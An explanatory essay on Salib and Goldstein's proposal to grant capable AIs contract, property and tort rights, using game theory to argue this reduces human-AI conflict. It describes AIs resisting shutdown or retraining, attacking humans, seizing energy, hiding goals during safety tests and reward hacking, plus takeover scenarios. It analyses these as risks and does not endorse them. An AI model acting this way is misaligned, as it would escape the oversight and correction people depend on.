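# The legal rights Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs, and how they would work

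## The proposal, the law it would change and the argument behind it

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Humans and corporations have it, but AI systems do not. A corporation, for example, can sign contracts, own buildings and sue people who damage them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable AIs a small part of legal personhood: the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. A tort is a civil wrong, such as deliberate damage, for which the injured party can sue. Lawyers call these three rights private law rights because people and companies hold them against one another.

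Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston and Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Their argument for AI rights starts from the possibility that AIs will attack people, while most others start from the possibility that AIs can suffer. An AI that can trade and keep what it earns has more to lose from a war with humans, and humans who profit from trading with it have more to lose from destroying it.

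The article took about two years to reach print. The University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* dates the draft to 1 August 2024. That September, Salib and Goldstein summarised the argument in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024) for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The *Virginia Law Review* published the final version in 2026. The mathematics did not change, but Salib and Goldstein stated their claim a little less confidently. In the abstract of the 2024 draft, humans and AIs "will be trapped" in a destructive conflict by default; in the published abstract they "will likely be". The final version also adds a reply to readers who doubt that law could make any difference.

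### The legal starting point

Under current law, an AI is software that belongs to whoever makes it. The owner may prompt, copy, restrict, modify or delete it at will, and courts and police will back the owner against anyone who interferes. The AI has no rights or duties, however capable it is. If someone makes a deal with the AI, that person can break the deal without penalty. If the person does pay, the owner can take the payment. The owner can also promise the AI a share and then break the promise. Salib and Goldstein call this arrangement the "state of nature", the philosophers' term for life without government, because the government doesn't protect the AI.

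AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts four American states that have banned legal personhood for AI by statute: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The first three acted between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee's governor signed its bill in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*. Other states may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. Bills of this type forbid AIs from owning property, among other things, according to AI Frontiers. In September, James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reported a similar plan from a Kentucky legislator.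 A legislature in a state with such a ban would probably have to repeal or amend it before adopting Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

### Which AIs the proposal covers

Salib and Goldstein write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human labour across much of the economy and pursue long-term plans. The definition doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious. They often say "AIs" for short, and they have in mind systems with three features.

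The AI's goals conflict at least partly with human goals, which is known as misalignment. Developers train modern AIs by rewarding behaviour rather than writing in goals directly, so an AI can learn goals they didn't intend. In one well-known case, an AI learning to race a boat in a video game received rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Conflict can also arise without misalignment. Two hostile groups of people could each build an AI that served them faithfully, and the AIs' goals would then conflict as the groups' goals do.

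The AI must also reason strategically, which means predicting what others will do and planning accordingly. Humans could easily shut down an AI that lacked this ability, because it would not anticipate the shutdown.

Finally, the AI has moderate power. Humans cannot reliably control it, but it would still suffer real losses in a conflict with them and gain from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein think rights make little difference below this range, because humans stay in charge anyway, and none above it, because the AI has nothing to fear from humans and no use for them. The range is wide, and they argue that even AIs far more capable than people could fall inside it. But they define it partly by the incentives that make trade attractive, so the conclusion that rights would help with moderate-power AIs is partly built into the definition. The proposal's usefulness also depends a good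 deal on how long AIs would stay in the range.

### The conflict game

If a company's AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, a replacement that shared 80 per cent would be worth much more, so the company has a strong incentive to delete or retrain the first one. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its own goals, so it has a strong incentive to resist. The company benefits from the shutdown, but everyone who might side with the company faces the danger of retaliation.

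Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between "humans" and "AIs", each of whom can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down, retraining them and totally controlling them. For AIs, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side would want its attack to leave the other unable to strike back. In each cell below, the AIs' payoff comes first.

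| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking gives the AIs more in both cases, and because the game is symmetrical, the same holds for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone.

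Threatening AIs with punishment, the obvious legal response, has no effect in this game. An AI that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to fear from deletion as a penalty, and a fine cannot deter an AI that owns nothing. The economist George Stigler made the same point about capital punishment, that someone who already faces the worst penalty has no further reason to hold back.

The exact figures do not matter, as Salib and Goldstein say, but their order does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because a one-sided attack yields more than peace. If fighting destroyed so much that a one-sided attack yielded only 2,500 for whichever side attacked, mutual peace would be an equilibrium without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, but they chose this one because it describes many conflicts and is the hardest to escape. The second reason is a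 good one for testing a remedy on this game, but it is not evidence that conflict would happen by default.

### How repeated trade changes the game

A voluntary trade is positive-sum, meaning that it leaves the parties better off in total. In the article's example, a good worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer sells for 3. The seller ends up with the payment of 3, and the buyer with a good worth 3 more than its price. An AI might similarly design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Neither side would risk such a deal if the other could take what it was offered and give nothing back, so the deal depends on a contract that a court will enforce.

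Trade earns a player only three units a round, compared with 5,000 for a successful surprise attack, but it can be repeated. Salib and Goldstein let the players choose in each round between trading and attacking, and any attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of peaceful trade, a player has earned 5,001 units, more than a successful surprise attack would have earned.

They also point to evidence from human conflicts. Saumitra Jha found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In a 1999 review, Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is decent support for the idea that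 trade reduces conflict, but all the parties were human, and neither side could copy itself or expect to stop needing the other's work.

Mutual attack remains a second equilibrium even when trade is possible, because a side that expects the other to attack gets 0 by trading and 1,000 by attacking. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other will. Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is still the natural choice because it yields so much more. That holds if the players expect a long run of trade, but not if they expect only just enough rounds for trade to yield more than attack. A player who expects 1,667 rounds, and so a total of 5,001 from trade, should trade only if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other side will too. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent with 2,000 expected rounds and to about 17 per cent with 3,334.

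Salib and Goldstein argue that law would be useful even if, as some sceptics hold, deeper incentives determine the outcome, because each side can learn from a statute what the other intends. Humans could grant the rights early, while they could still force AIs to work for them. Since humans would be giving something up, this would be more believable than a promise. Salib and Goldstein want the rights in place by the time the first AI reaches moderate power, and preferably as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit.

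### Two assumptions in the arithmetic

The model fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, whenever the attack comes. An AI that has earned 3,000 over 1,000 rounds of trade would gain only 2,000 by attacking, because the 5,000 replaces its earnings instead of adding to them. After 1,667 rounds, an attack would make it poorer. It is hard to see why attackers would lose their earnings. If an AI had bought chips with them and its attack succeeded, it would still have the chips that survived the fighting. If attackers keep what they have earned, an attack adds 5,000 to their total however long the peace has lasted, and only the prospect of future trade deters them. The gain from attacking might even grow, since trade would have made the victim richer.

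The article's appendix depends entirely on this assumption. In it, Salib and Goldstein shorten the game to three rounds. Mutual trade earns each side 4 a round, a one-sided attack brings the attacker's total to 10, and a mutual attack leaves each side with 2. Three rounds of trade earn 12, which is more than 10, so the players trade throughout. But if attackers kept their earlier gains, a player with 8 could attack in the last round and finish with 18. Both players would therefore attack in that round. Knowing this, they would also attack in the second round and, by the same reasoning, in the first, so they would never trade.

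A game without a known last round avoids this unravelling, and Salib and Goldstein do say in a footnote that cooperation requires one. The future then has to count for enough, which brings in discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones. Another footnote sets the matter aside on the ground that discounting would, in general, simply mean more rounds. That is true only for very patient players. Let *d* be the present value of one unit that arrives a round from now. An endless run of trade is then worth

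3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9995 the footnote is right: the endless run is worth 6,000, and trade passes 5,000 after 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. At 0.999 the endless run is worth 3,000, and no number of rounds will do.

How demanding this is depends on how often the parties trade. If they trade once a day, 0.9994 means discounting the future by about 20 per cent a year, and many businesses are more patient than that. If they trade once a year, it means discounting by only 0.06 per cent a year, and almost no one is that patient. The figure also has to cover the risk that trade ends for some other reason. A one-in-a-thousand chance per round that the AI stops needing humans is enough by itself to prevent cooperation.

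The payoffs are only illustrative, so none of this refutes the proposal. In general, *d* must exceed 1 minus the gain from one round divided by the prize for attacking. If the prize were worth 100 rounds of trade instead of 1,667, any *d* above 0.99 would be enough. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, which would produce large gains in a short time. The real disagreement is over the ratio of gain to prize, which the model takes as given.

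### Whether human labour stays valuable

The gain from each round depends on humans having something to sell. At first they can sell resources, including nearly all the world's computers, but AIs would need to buy these only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that after that, the scheme works only if human labour is still valuable to AIs. If it is not, seizing what humans own becomes the AIs' best strategy again.

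Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to do every economically valuable task more efficiently than people. They hope that trade between people and AIs will still be worthwhile because of comparative advantage, which depends on what a worker gives up by doing a job. In their example, a tax lawyer named Alice bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost billing, so she hires Betty.

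The economist Noah Smith has applied this reasoning to AI. Alice is short of time, whereas an AI can copy itself, so the outcome depends on which resource limits the number of copies. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, steering a repair robot takes chip time away from finding primes. Humans do not need AI chips to live, so the AI gains by paying them to maintain its servers. If it is short of energy, however, humans need that resource too, and the AI, being more efficient, would use less of it by doing the repairs itself. It then has an incentive to take over the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

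Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the scarce input. Energy could also become the scarce input, since an AI that keeps adding chips needs more power to run them.

Even in the favourable case, comparative advantage shows that some trade is worthwhile but not how much it is worth. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains tend to grow with the AI's abilities, because its time on its best task becomes more valuable. But the most an AI would pay a human for a job is the value of the chip time it would otherwise spend on it. Greater ability makes each hour of chip time more valuable but also reduces the hours the job would take, so the value of the time saved could rise or fall. If the gain from each round of trade fell from 3 to 0.3, it would take 16,667 rounds for the total gain to pass 5,000, and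 *d* would have to exceed 0.99994.

The destruction a war would cause is another reason for restraint, and it does not depend on labour. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect to win 40 per cent of the total on average. Both would do better under any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40 per cent, but each would have to trust the other to keep to it.

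### What a right must do to help

By this argument, a right granted for the sake of safety should be positive-sum. If a right only moves value from humans to AIs, as a right not to be deleted would if granted on its own, humans will always have a reason to repeal it, and AIs would know that.

Ordinary courts must also be able to enforce it, as they could a contract to pay for one vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore do not propose a grand contract in which humans and AIs promise not to attack each other. If one side attacked and won, no court would be left to hear the complaint.

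The right must also remain worth honouring once AIs are stronger than when they received it. A right that is harmless at first could still fail this test badly if it let AIs gain power quickly, because humans who saw that coming would have a reason to attack before it happened.

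## The three rights: contract, property and tort claims

Suppose an AI needs computing time to search for prime numbers, and a drug company has spare chips and wants a vaccine. The AI offers to design the vaccine in exchange for 10,000 hours on the chips, to use as it likes. Both would gain, but current law lets the drug company take the design and then refuse to provide the computing time. It also lets the AI's developer seize the time or delete the AI. The right to contract would address the refusal, property rights the seizure, and tort claims the deletion.

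### Contract

Salib and Goldstein treat contract as the central right, and property and tort claims as the rights that make it worth having. They start from an ordinary sale, in which the buyer (here the drug company) decides whether to pay and the seller (the AI) decides whether to deliver. The buyer's payoff is listed first.

| | No court enforces the deal | A court enforces the deal |
|---|---|---|
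| **Both perform** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Only the buyer defaults** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Only the seller defaults** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Both default** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a court to enforce it, the sale is a small prisoner's dilemma. A party that defaults earns 5 instead of 3 if the other side performs, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side defaults too. Both sides can see this, so they probably won't negotiate.

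With access to a court, the AI can sue a drug company that withholds the computing time, and the judge will make the company hand over the time or its value. Legal costs leave each side with 2 instead of 3. Keeping the deal is now the better choice for each side whatever the other does, so most deals never reach a court. This works even if the AI doesn't care about human health and the company doesn't care about prime numbers, because each has a reason to do something the other wants.

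Courts can still enforce a small deal after someone breaks it, whereas they might not survive the breach of a treaty not to attack. For example, a judge could order a company to release 10,000 hours of computing time. Small deals also let each side get what it wants gradually, without having to seize it all at once.

But a low-priced deal can still do enormous damage. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan asked Salib about a vaccine that works at first and kills people five years later. Salib replied that the time limit for suing usually starts when the victim discovers the injury or reasonably could have, so the buyer could still sue. That would help if the vaccine harmed some of the people who took it. If it killed most of humanity, the sale would have been an attack, and a court could do no more about it than about a broken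 treaty. Contract law is therefore weakest when buyers cannot check the work and a hidden fault could be catastrophic.

Filan also asked whether reputation could replace law, since many purchases are too small to be worth a lawsuit. Salib agreed reputation matters a lot, but said it works best in close communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Large economies also depend on deals between strangers, who need the courts as a backstop. In the vaccine case, reputation might stop the drug company from cheating, but the developer could still take the computing time without breaking any promise.

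### Property

An AI that wins its case against the drug company gains nothing if someone else can then take the computing time. Salib and Goldstein therefore include property rights, which they say must cover money. The AI can barter for computing time only because the drug company owns chips. A health ministry with no chips to spare would have to pay the AI in money, which the AI would then use to rent chips elsewhere. AIs can't do that today. Salib told Filan that banks probably aren't allowed to open accounts for AIs, and that any coins in an AI's digital wallet belong by default to the company that owns the AI.

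Property rights also protect the people who trade with AIs. The drug company would be unwise to provide computing time in advance if the AI had no assets for a court to seize. A new AI might own nothing, but Salib pointed out that the law doesn't have to let it escape its debts through bankruptcy, so a court could make it pay out of later earnings.

The most important asset is the AI's own weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who controls them can run, retrain or delete the AI. Salib and Goldstein do not say who would own the weights. They suggest only that AIs might have a duty to share copies of them as part of a monitoring system.

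Filan suggested that a right to property has to begin with something like a right to one's own body. Salib agreed, saying that an AI can't bargain freely if its developer may direct all of its time. But an AI could control its own time without owning every copy of its weights. Filan suggested that a company might release an AI and keep training a copy. Salib thought this might work, since training the copy wouldn't change the released AI, although that AI might object to the competition. The copy would be just as capable, so it would seem to qualify for rights too.

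Salib said that if AIs could refuse further training, the first one to receive rights might limit how capable training could make them, and that this might be a good thing. Who controls the weights therefore has large consequences for AI development, but the article leaves that question open.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes giving AIs ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist. This ownership would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity, and deleting an AI would be a crime. She argues that AIs would try to take over mainly because humans can turn them off.

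Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI would earn its computing time by selling something people want, whereas Sekatskaya's would give it a right to some computing time, which someone would have to provide. The cost depends on what counts as existing. Storing the weights takes only disk space, but running the AI continuously takes expensive chips. If humans got only a promise of peace in return, they would have the same reason to repeal this right as any other right that only moves value to AIs.

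Sekatskaya proposes a general settlement between humans and AIs, so she also has to explain who would enforce it. She answers that there would be many AIs, and that if one tried to seize power, humans and the other AIs would share an interest in stopping it. Salib and Goldstein's two-player model has no such third parties, and they think it plausible that copies of the first AGI would act as one if they had identical goals and could coordinate. In that case, the AIs that Sekatskaya expects to help stop an attempt to seize power would join it instead.

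### Tort claims

An AI with an enforceable contract and a bank account is still in a weak bargaining position if others are legally free to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein say that offers to such an AI would be more like threats than bargains. The drug company, for example, could demand the vaccine for free and threaten to wipe the AI's servers if it refused.

They compare this with the Portuguese Inquisition, drawing on the historian Pieter Emmer. Inquisitors confiscated their victims' assets, so they had a reason to pursue wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones because they could not recover a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. Similarly, a drug company would hesitate to pay an AI in advance if a rival could lawfully delete it the following week.

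Claims for deliberate harm are therefore essential to the proposal. In the AXRP interview, Salib gave the examples of smashing an AI's computing cluster and stealing its money. Claims for negligence, or careless harm, may not be essential. Salib and Goldstein suggest that denying AIs these claims might be efficient if AIs are extremely good at protecting themselves against other people's carelessness. For instance, a technician might unplug the wrong server and destroy a week of an AI's work. If the AI could have kept a backup for almost nothing, making it bear the loss gives it a reason to keep one. This assumes the AI is allowed to make and control backups, which again depends on who controls its weights.

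Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other details are vague. They ask whether an AI could sue for deliberate infliction of emotional distress, and what that would mean for an AI without emotions. They leave these questions to later work and say only that human safety should guide the answers.

Salib told Filan that AIs would need an entitlement not to be simply turned off, similar to the law of wrongful death. Relatives or the estate bring a wrongful death claim, and someone would have to do the same for a deleted AI. Salib and Goldstein reject this protection as a safety measure on its own. It has a better chance of lasting as part of the package of rights, since people who buy from an AI would lose a supplier if someone deleted it, but an AI whose work nobody wants would have no customers to defend it. The article does not settle whether a data centre could stop running an AI that had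 failed to pay its rent.

### Due process

None of these rights would protect an AI much without a fair hearing. Salib and Goldstein say that AIs would also need due process, at least in contract, property and tort cases. The United States Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process, which usually requires notice of the case and a chance to answer it before a neutral judge. In the vaccine case, due process would prevent a court from cancelling the AI's computing time just because the developer asked.

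A hearing takes time, which could be dangerous if the AI is a threat. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider AIs with a much stronger status, that of natural persons with something like a right to continued existence. They argue that American law would still let humans suspend such an AI in almost every situation where safety required it, as long as they stored its weights and current state and reviewed the decision regularly. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If they are right, due process for a few private law rights should not prevent an emergency shutdown. But an AI makes no progress towards its goals while suspended, so it might resist a long suspension almost as hard as deletion.

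### The comparison with corporations

Almost every legal system already gives these rights to corporations, which Salib and Goldstein describe as nonhuman agents with their own goals. So courts know how to handle a rights holder that has no body or feelings.

Corporations have human shareholders, who receive the profits, and human directors, who make the decisions and can be personally liable for some of them. An AI with Salib and Goldstein's rights would have neither, and it would spend its earnings on its own goals. According to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), corporate personhood was meant to let people pool their resources and limit their liability, not to accommodate autonomous economic agents. Laws often acquire new uses, so this history doesn't settle whether AIs should have such rights, but it explains why company law assumes human control. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose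 personhood for AI, recommend control by natural persons, among other things, in *The Rights Monster* (2026). The proposed A-corp would bring back human owners but leave management to AIs.

The economics differ too. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could divide a business among many of them, each with too little money to pay for the harm it caused. Many entities might also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. A buyer with a faulty vaccine might find that the seller had no money and that thousands of other buyers were suing over the same fault.

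Unlike Zucca's entities, the AIs in Salib and Goldstein's proposal would not have owners who want to limit their liability. The first problem would therefore arise only if an AI could create companies or copies of itself to avoid its debts, but the problem of shared defects would arise either way.

### When the rights would begin

Salib and Goldstein think AIs should have these rights by the time the first moderate-power AI arrives. Because that arrival will probably be hard to predict, they would rather grant the rights too early than too late.

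Salib and Goldstein argue, by analogy with the law on children's contracts, that AIs should receive the rights only once they can reliably use them to their own benefit. In most American states a child can cancel a contract, except one for necessities such as food, because children might otherwise harm themselves by agreeing to foolish bargains. As examples of AIs that bargain badly, Salib and Goldstein mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer an unauthorised discount, and another chatbot that a customer talked into taking 80 per cent off an £8,000 order. Both were simple customer-service systems, and the companies, not the chatbots, stood to lose money.

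The rule for children's contracts would not work as a halfway stage for AIs. If the AI could cancel the vaccine contract at will, it could use up the computing time and then withdraw, so the drug company would refuse to deal with it. AIs could get property rights and tort claims before contract rights. Children can own things, and an adult can sue on their behalf, so an AI could similarly have a human trustee until it was ready to make its own contracts.

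Salib and Goldstein think the best argument against granting AIs rights early is that the decision might be impossible to reverse. Once AIs were part of everyday economic life, humans might never agree to withdraw the rights. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would probably want to withdraw them only after something terrible, such as a failed AI takeover. People would then unite, they argue, and the rights would not stop them. This is plausible for a sudden disaster, but less so if AIs slowly and lawfully bought up most of the world's chips. The reply also weakens the case for the rights, because an AI has less reason to rely on a right that humans can easily cancel. A power to suspend individual AIs, with regular review, might be a better safeguard than a power to cancel all AIs' rights at once.

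### Whether companies would still build such AIs

A developer that spends billions of dollars on an AI expects to own what the AI produces. If the AI could leave and work for itself, the developer might never recover its money. When Filan raised this problem, Salib described two versions of the proposal.

One option is for a legislature to give the rights to every AI above a certain level of capability. Salib agreed that this would make it very hard to profit from such AIs. Companies might move to another country, keep their AIs below the threshold, or build AIs that are less able to pursue their own goals. Some people who worry about AI would welcome the last two outcomes, but a move abroad would not reduce the danger.

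In the other version, the AI owes its developer a share of its revenue, perhaps 15 or 20 per cent, until the investors have received a fixed multiple of what they put in. Salib modelled this on OpenAI's capped returns for investors and mentioned a multiple of 100. He argued that an AI would prefer this arrangement to never existing. If a company had spent $10 billion, the AI would owe $1 trillion at that multiple. At 20 per cent, it would need $5 trillion in revenue to pay off the debt, which could take a very long time.

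The payments would also make peace less attractive to the AI. In Salib and Goldstein's model, paying 20 per cent would reduce the AI's gain from each trade from 3 to 2.4, so it would need 2,084 rounds instead of 1,667 to earn more than it would from a successful attack. Salib accepted that where trade was only just better than attacking, the payments could make war the better choice for the AI. Filan pointed out that a cap helps because the payments eventually end.

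Salib also said that he and Goldstein were writing a paper on how these rights could benefit people even if AIs were perfectly aligned. Part of the argument is that prices carry information. An AI that only wanted to help people would still have to decide whether to work on vaccines or bridges, and knowing what people would pay for each would help it choose.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes a related case from the history of unfree labour. It cites Markevich and Zhuravskaya's finding that the abolition of serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent and GDP by nearly 18 per cent. It also cites Kornai's finding that energy workers in East Germany's planned economy were less than half as productive as those in West Germany.

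These comparisons are only suggestive for AI. Serfs had little reason to work hard for someone else's benefit, whereas developers can train an AI to work hard without paying it. A misaligned AI might still hold back effort, in which case paying it could help. The East German comparison also reflects differences in management, investment and prices, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the lack of free labour. Even if freeing AIs made society richer, their developers could lose money. Windfall Trust implicitly accepts this when it notes that the evidence doesn't show unfree labour to be unprofitable. A legislature that wanted the growth and wanted companies to keep building AIs would have to decide how to pay those companies.

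## Rights refused or left open, and the duties attached

Many proposals for AI rights begin with protection from the worst treatment, such as needless deletion. Salib and Goldstein call these protections basic negative rights. Under their own proposal, tort claims would give an AI some protection from destruction, but they argue that negative rights alone would not keep people safe.

### Protection from the worst treatment

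The simplest negative right would forbid humans from deleting an AI or switching it off permanently. A broader version would also forbid them from changing its goals without its consent. Neither would ensure that the AI could pursue its goals, because its owner could still make it work all the time, or keep it in existence but give nearly all its computers to a successor.

To model this, Salib and Goldstein change the original conflict game so that humans choose between exploiting and ignoring AIs, and AIs choose between attacking and obeying. The AIs' payoff is again listed first.

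| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Exploited AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they obey. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting obedient AIs and 3,000 by ignoring them, so they exploit them. Exploitation met with obedience is the only equilibrium, and both sides do better than in a war. But this peace depends on humans treating AIs badly. If humans left the AIs alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

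In the original game, humans who attacked peaceful AIs got 5,000 and the AIs got nothing. The negative rights in effect transfer 1,500 of that to the AIs. The transfer has to be more than 1,000, or the AIs would rather fight, and less than 2,000, or humans would rather ignore the AIs. If a one-sided attack paid 3,999 instead of 5,000, the transfer would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. A suitable transfer exists only if a one-sided attack pays more than 4,000, the sum of the payoffs from mutual attack and mutual peace.

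Salib and Goldstein conclude that in the second case negative rights "absolutely cannot work" to produce a safe equilibrium. That is too strong, because it assumes each side must settle on one choice. If the transfer is 1,001 and the players can choose at random, there is an equilibrium in which the AIs attack about once in 500 games, which is much better than certain war. With the same transfer and a prize of 3,500, they would attack about a third of the time. So negative rights gradually become less effective as the payoffs change.

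The more serious problem is that AIs might not believe the promise. Humans would gain by breaking it, and would have more reason to do so as AIs became more capable. The Greek historian Thucydides thought that Sparta went to war with Athens because it feared Athens's growing power. Political scientists use the term Thucydides Trap for situations like this, in which a side that expects to be weaker later has a reason to attack now. Humans who expected AIs to overtake them would be in Sparta's position. AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first, and both sides would be back in the original game.

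### Rights based on consciousness

Many people who favour negative rights for AIs do so because AIs might become conscious or able to suffer. Salib and Goldstein think that even these people should consider arguing from human safety instead. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough to make a being matter morally or whether it must also feel pleasure or pain, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. A legislature that chose the wrong theory might deny protection to AIs that suffer. People also rarely grant rights out of kindness when those rights would burden them. Many consumers, for example, will pay little to prevent animals from suffering in factory farms.

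A right to trade benefits humans as well. The case for it depends on how AIs behave, which people can observe, but also on their goals, which are harder to observe. Salib and Goldstein themselves cite experiments in which AIs hid their goals during safety tests.

Salib and Goldstein add that private law rights would improve AIs' lives, if AIs have lives that can go well or badly. A forum post, *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, gives a reason to agree: the wellbeing of human adults depends largely on their freedom to earn, own things and make their own choices, and future AIs may resemble them in this. That is plausible for an AI that can use such freedom. But an AI that could suffer and had nothing to sell would be in much the same position as a farm animal, and the safety argument would give no reason to protect it.

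Even a capable AI might need more protection than a company has. Alexander and Simon quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who writes that corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder", because governments can dissolve corporations at will. Alexander and Simon also suggest that lawmakers could use principles for deciding under uncertainty until scientists agree which AIs qualify as persons. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI welfare may eventually matter morally, but say their conclusions concern only human safety.

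### Political rights

Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should be able to vote, speak freely or give money to campaigns, but they describe two views of what political rights do. On the distributional view, politics is mainly a contest over public money, so giving AIs political rights would commit humans to giving them a share of government spending. AIs would have the same reasons to doubt this promised transfer as any other. On the procedural view, political rights let people defend the rules they depend on. Without political rights, AIs might formally keep their property rights while a legislature taxed away nearly everything they earned.

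The treatment of foreigners is a reason to doubt that this would happen. American courts enforce the contracts of non-citizens and foreign companies, although non-citizens cannot vote in federal elections and foreign companies operating abroad have no constitutional right to free speech. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. The comparison is imperfect because foreigners often have a government of their own that can retaliate. Salib and Goldstein conclude that their framework makes "no strong prediction" about political rights.

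Later, however, they suggest forbidding AIs to invest in political influence. That would rule out campaign contributions and probably paid lobbying, leaving only voting and unpaid speech undecided. The ban would address a real danger. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes how AI-run companies could turn wealth into political power, and cites *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the US Supreme Court let corporations spend without limit on political speech if they act independently of candidates. But a ban would also take away one of the AIs' main lawful defences against ruinous taxes, and would be hard to enforce, because people whose jobs depended on an AI might campaign for it without being paid to.

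### Self-improvement, copying and privacy

Salib and Goldstein are more definite about three rights that they think would make people less safe. One is a right to self-improvement. Humans have something like it in American states whose constitutions guarantee public schooling, but a child takes years to learn. An AI might become much more capable very quickly, and humans who expected this would have less reason to honour its other rights. (In a footnote, they cite Salib's own argument that AIs would have reasons not to improve themselves rapidly.)

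The matching duty would forbid AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight. A variation would stop them from getting better at tasks that they value but humans still do best, so that humans would still have something to sell. People would then miss out on better AI services in those areas. The duty would apply only to AIs, so a developer could still train a more capable successor unless another law prevented it.

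Salib and Goldstein would also refuse AIs a right to reproduce. The Supreme Court has called reproduction "one of the basic civil rights of man", but having and raising a child takes far more time and effort than copying a file. AIs that could copy themselves freely might soon outnumber people many times over, and if the copies worked together, they might no longer have enough reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein propose no specific duty to match this refusal. An AI would need many copies to carry out the billions of contracts they hope for, so a complete ban on copying would get in the way. They object to copying "without any oversight", which leaves room for licences.

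Salib and Goldstein would also refuse AIs comprehensive privacy, because AIs could use it to develop dangerous abilities in secret. Humans could also easily misjudge the strength of an AI whose abilities they could not examine, and the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about which is stronger. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs might have to disclose information to regulators, as public companies do, and keep records of how they use their computing power. If AIs also had to share their weights, regulators could run a copy to see how an AI would bargain or fight. This would help with monitoring, but AIs might reasonably fear it as preparation for an attack.

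### Penalties

Once an AI has property and can trade, it has something to lose, so the threat of punishment can deter it. A court could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business, as the authorities can stop a dishonest lawyer from practising. Salib and Goldstein therefore think AIs must have rights before legal duties can influence them.

Ordinary damages, which are based on harm, would not work well for these duties. If an AI secretly spent a month of computing time making itself better at designing weapons but had not yet harmed anyone, it would owe nothing. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI become too powerful to govern. The penalties would probably seem severe by human standards, but a very capable AI should find it easier than a person to obey the rules. If the penalties were too severe, AIs might be unable to do business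 at all.

Penalties must also account for violations that nobody discovers. If regulators catch one violation in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain, but a court cannot take more than the AI owns. *Human Indignity* raises the opposite problem, that super-rich AIs could break the law and simply pay the fines. And if a violation would make an AI powerful enough to ignore the courts, no penalty would deter it. Penalties are therefore better at deterring gradual steps towards power than a single large step.

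### Training AIs to obey the law

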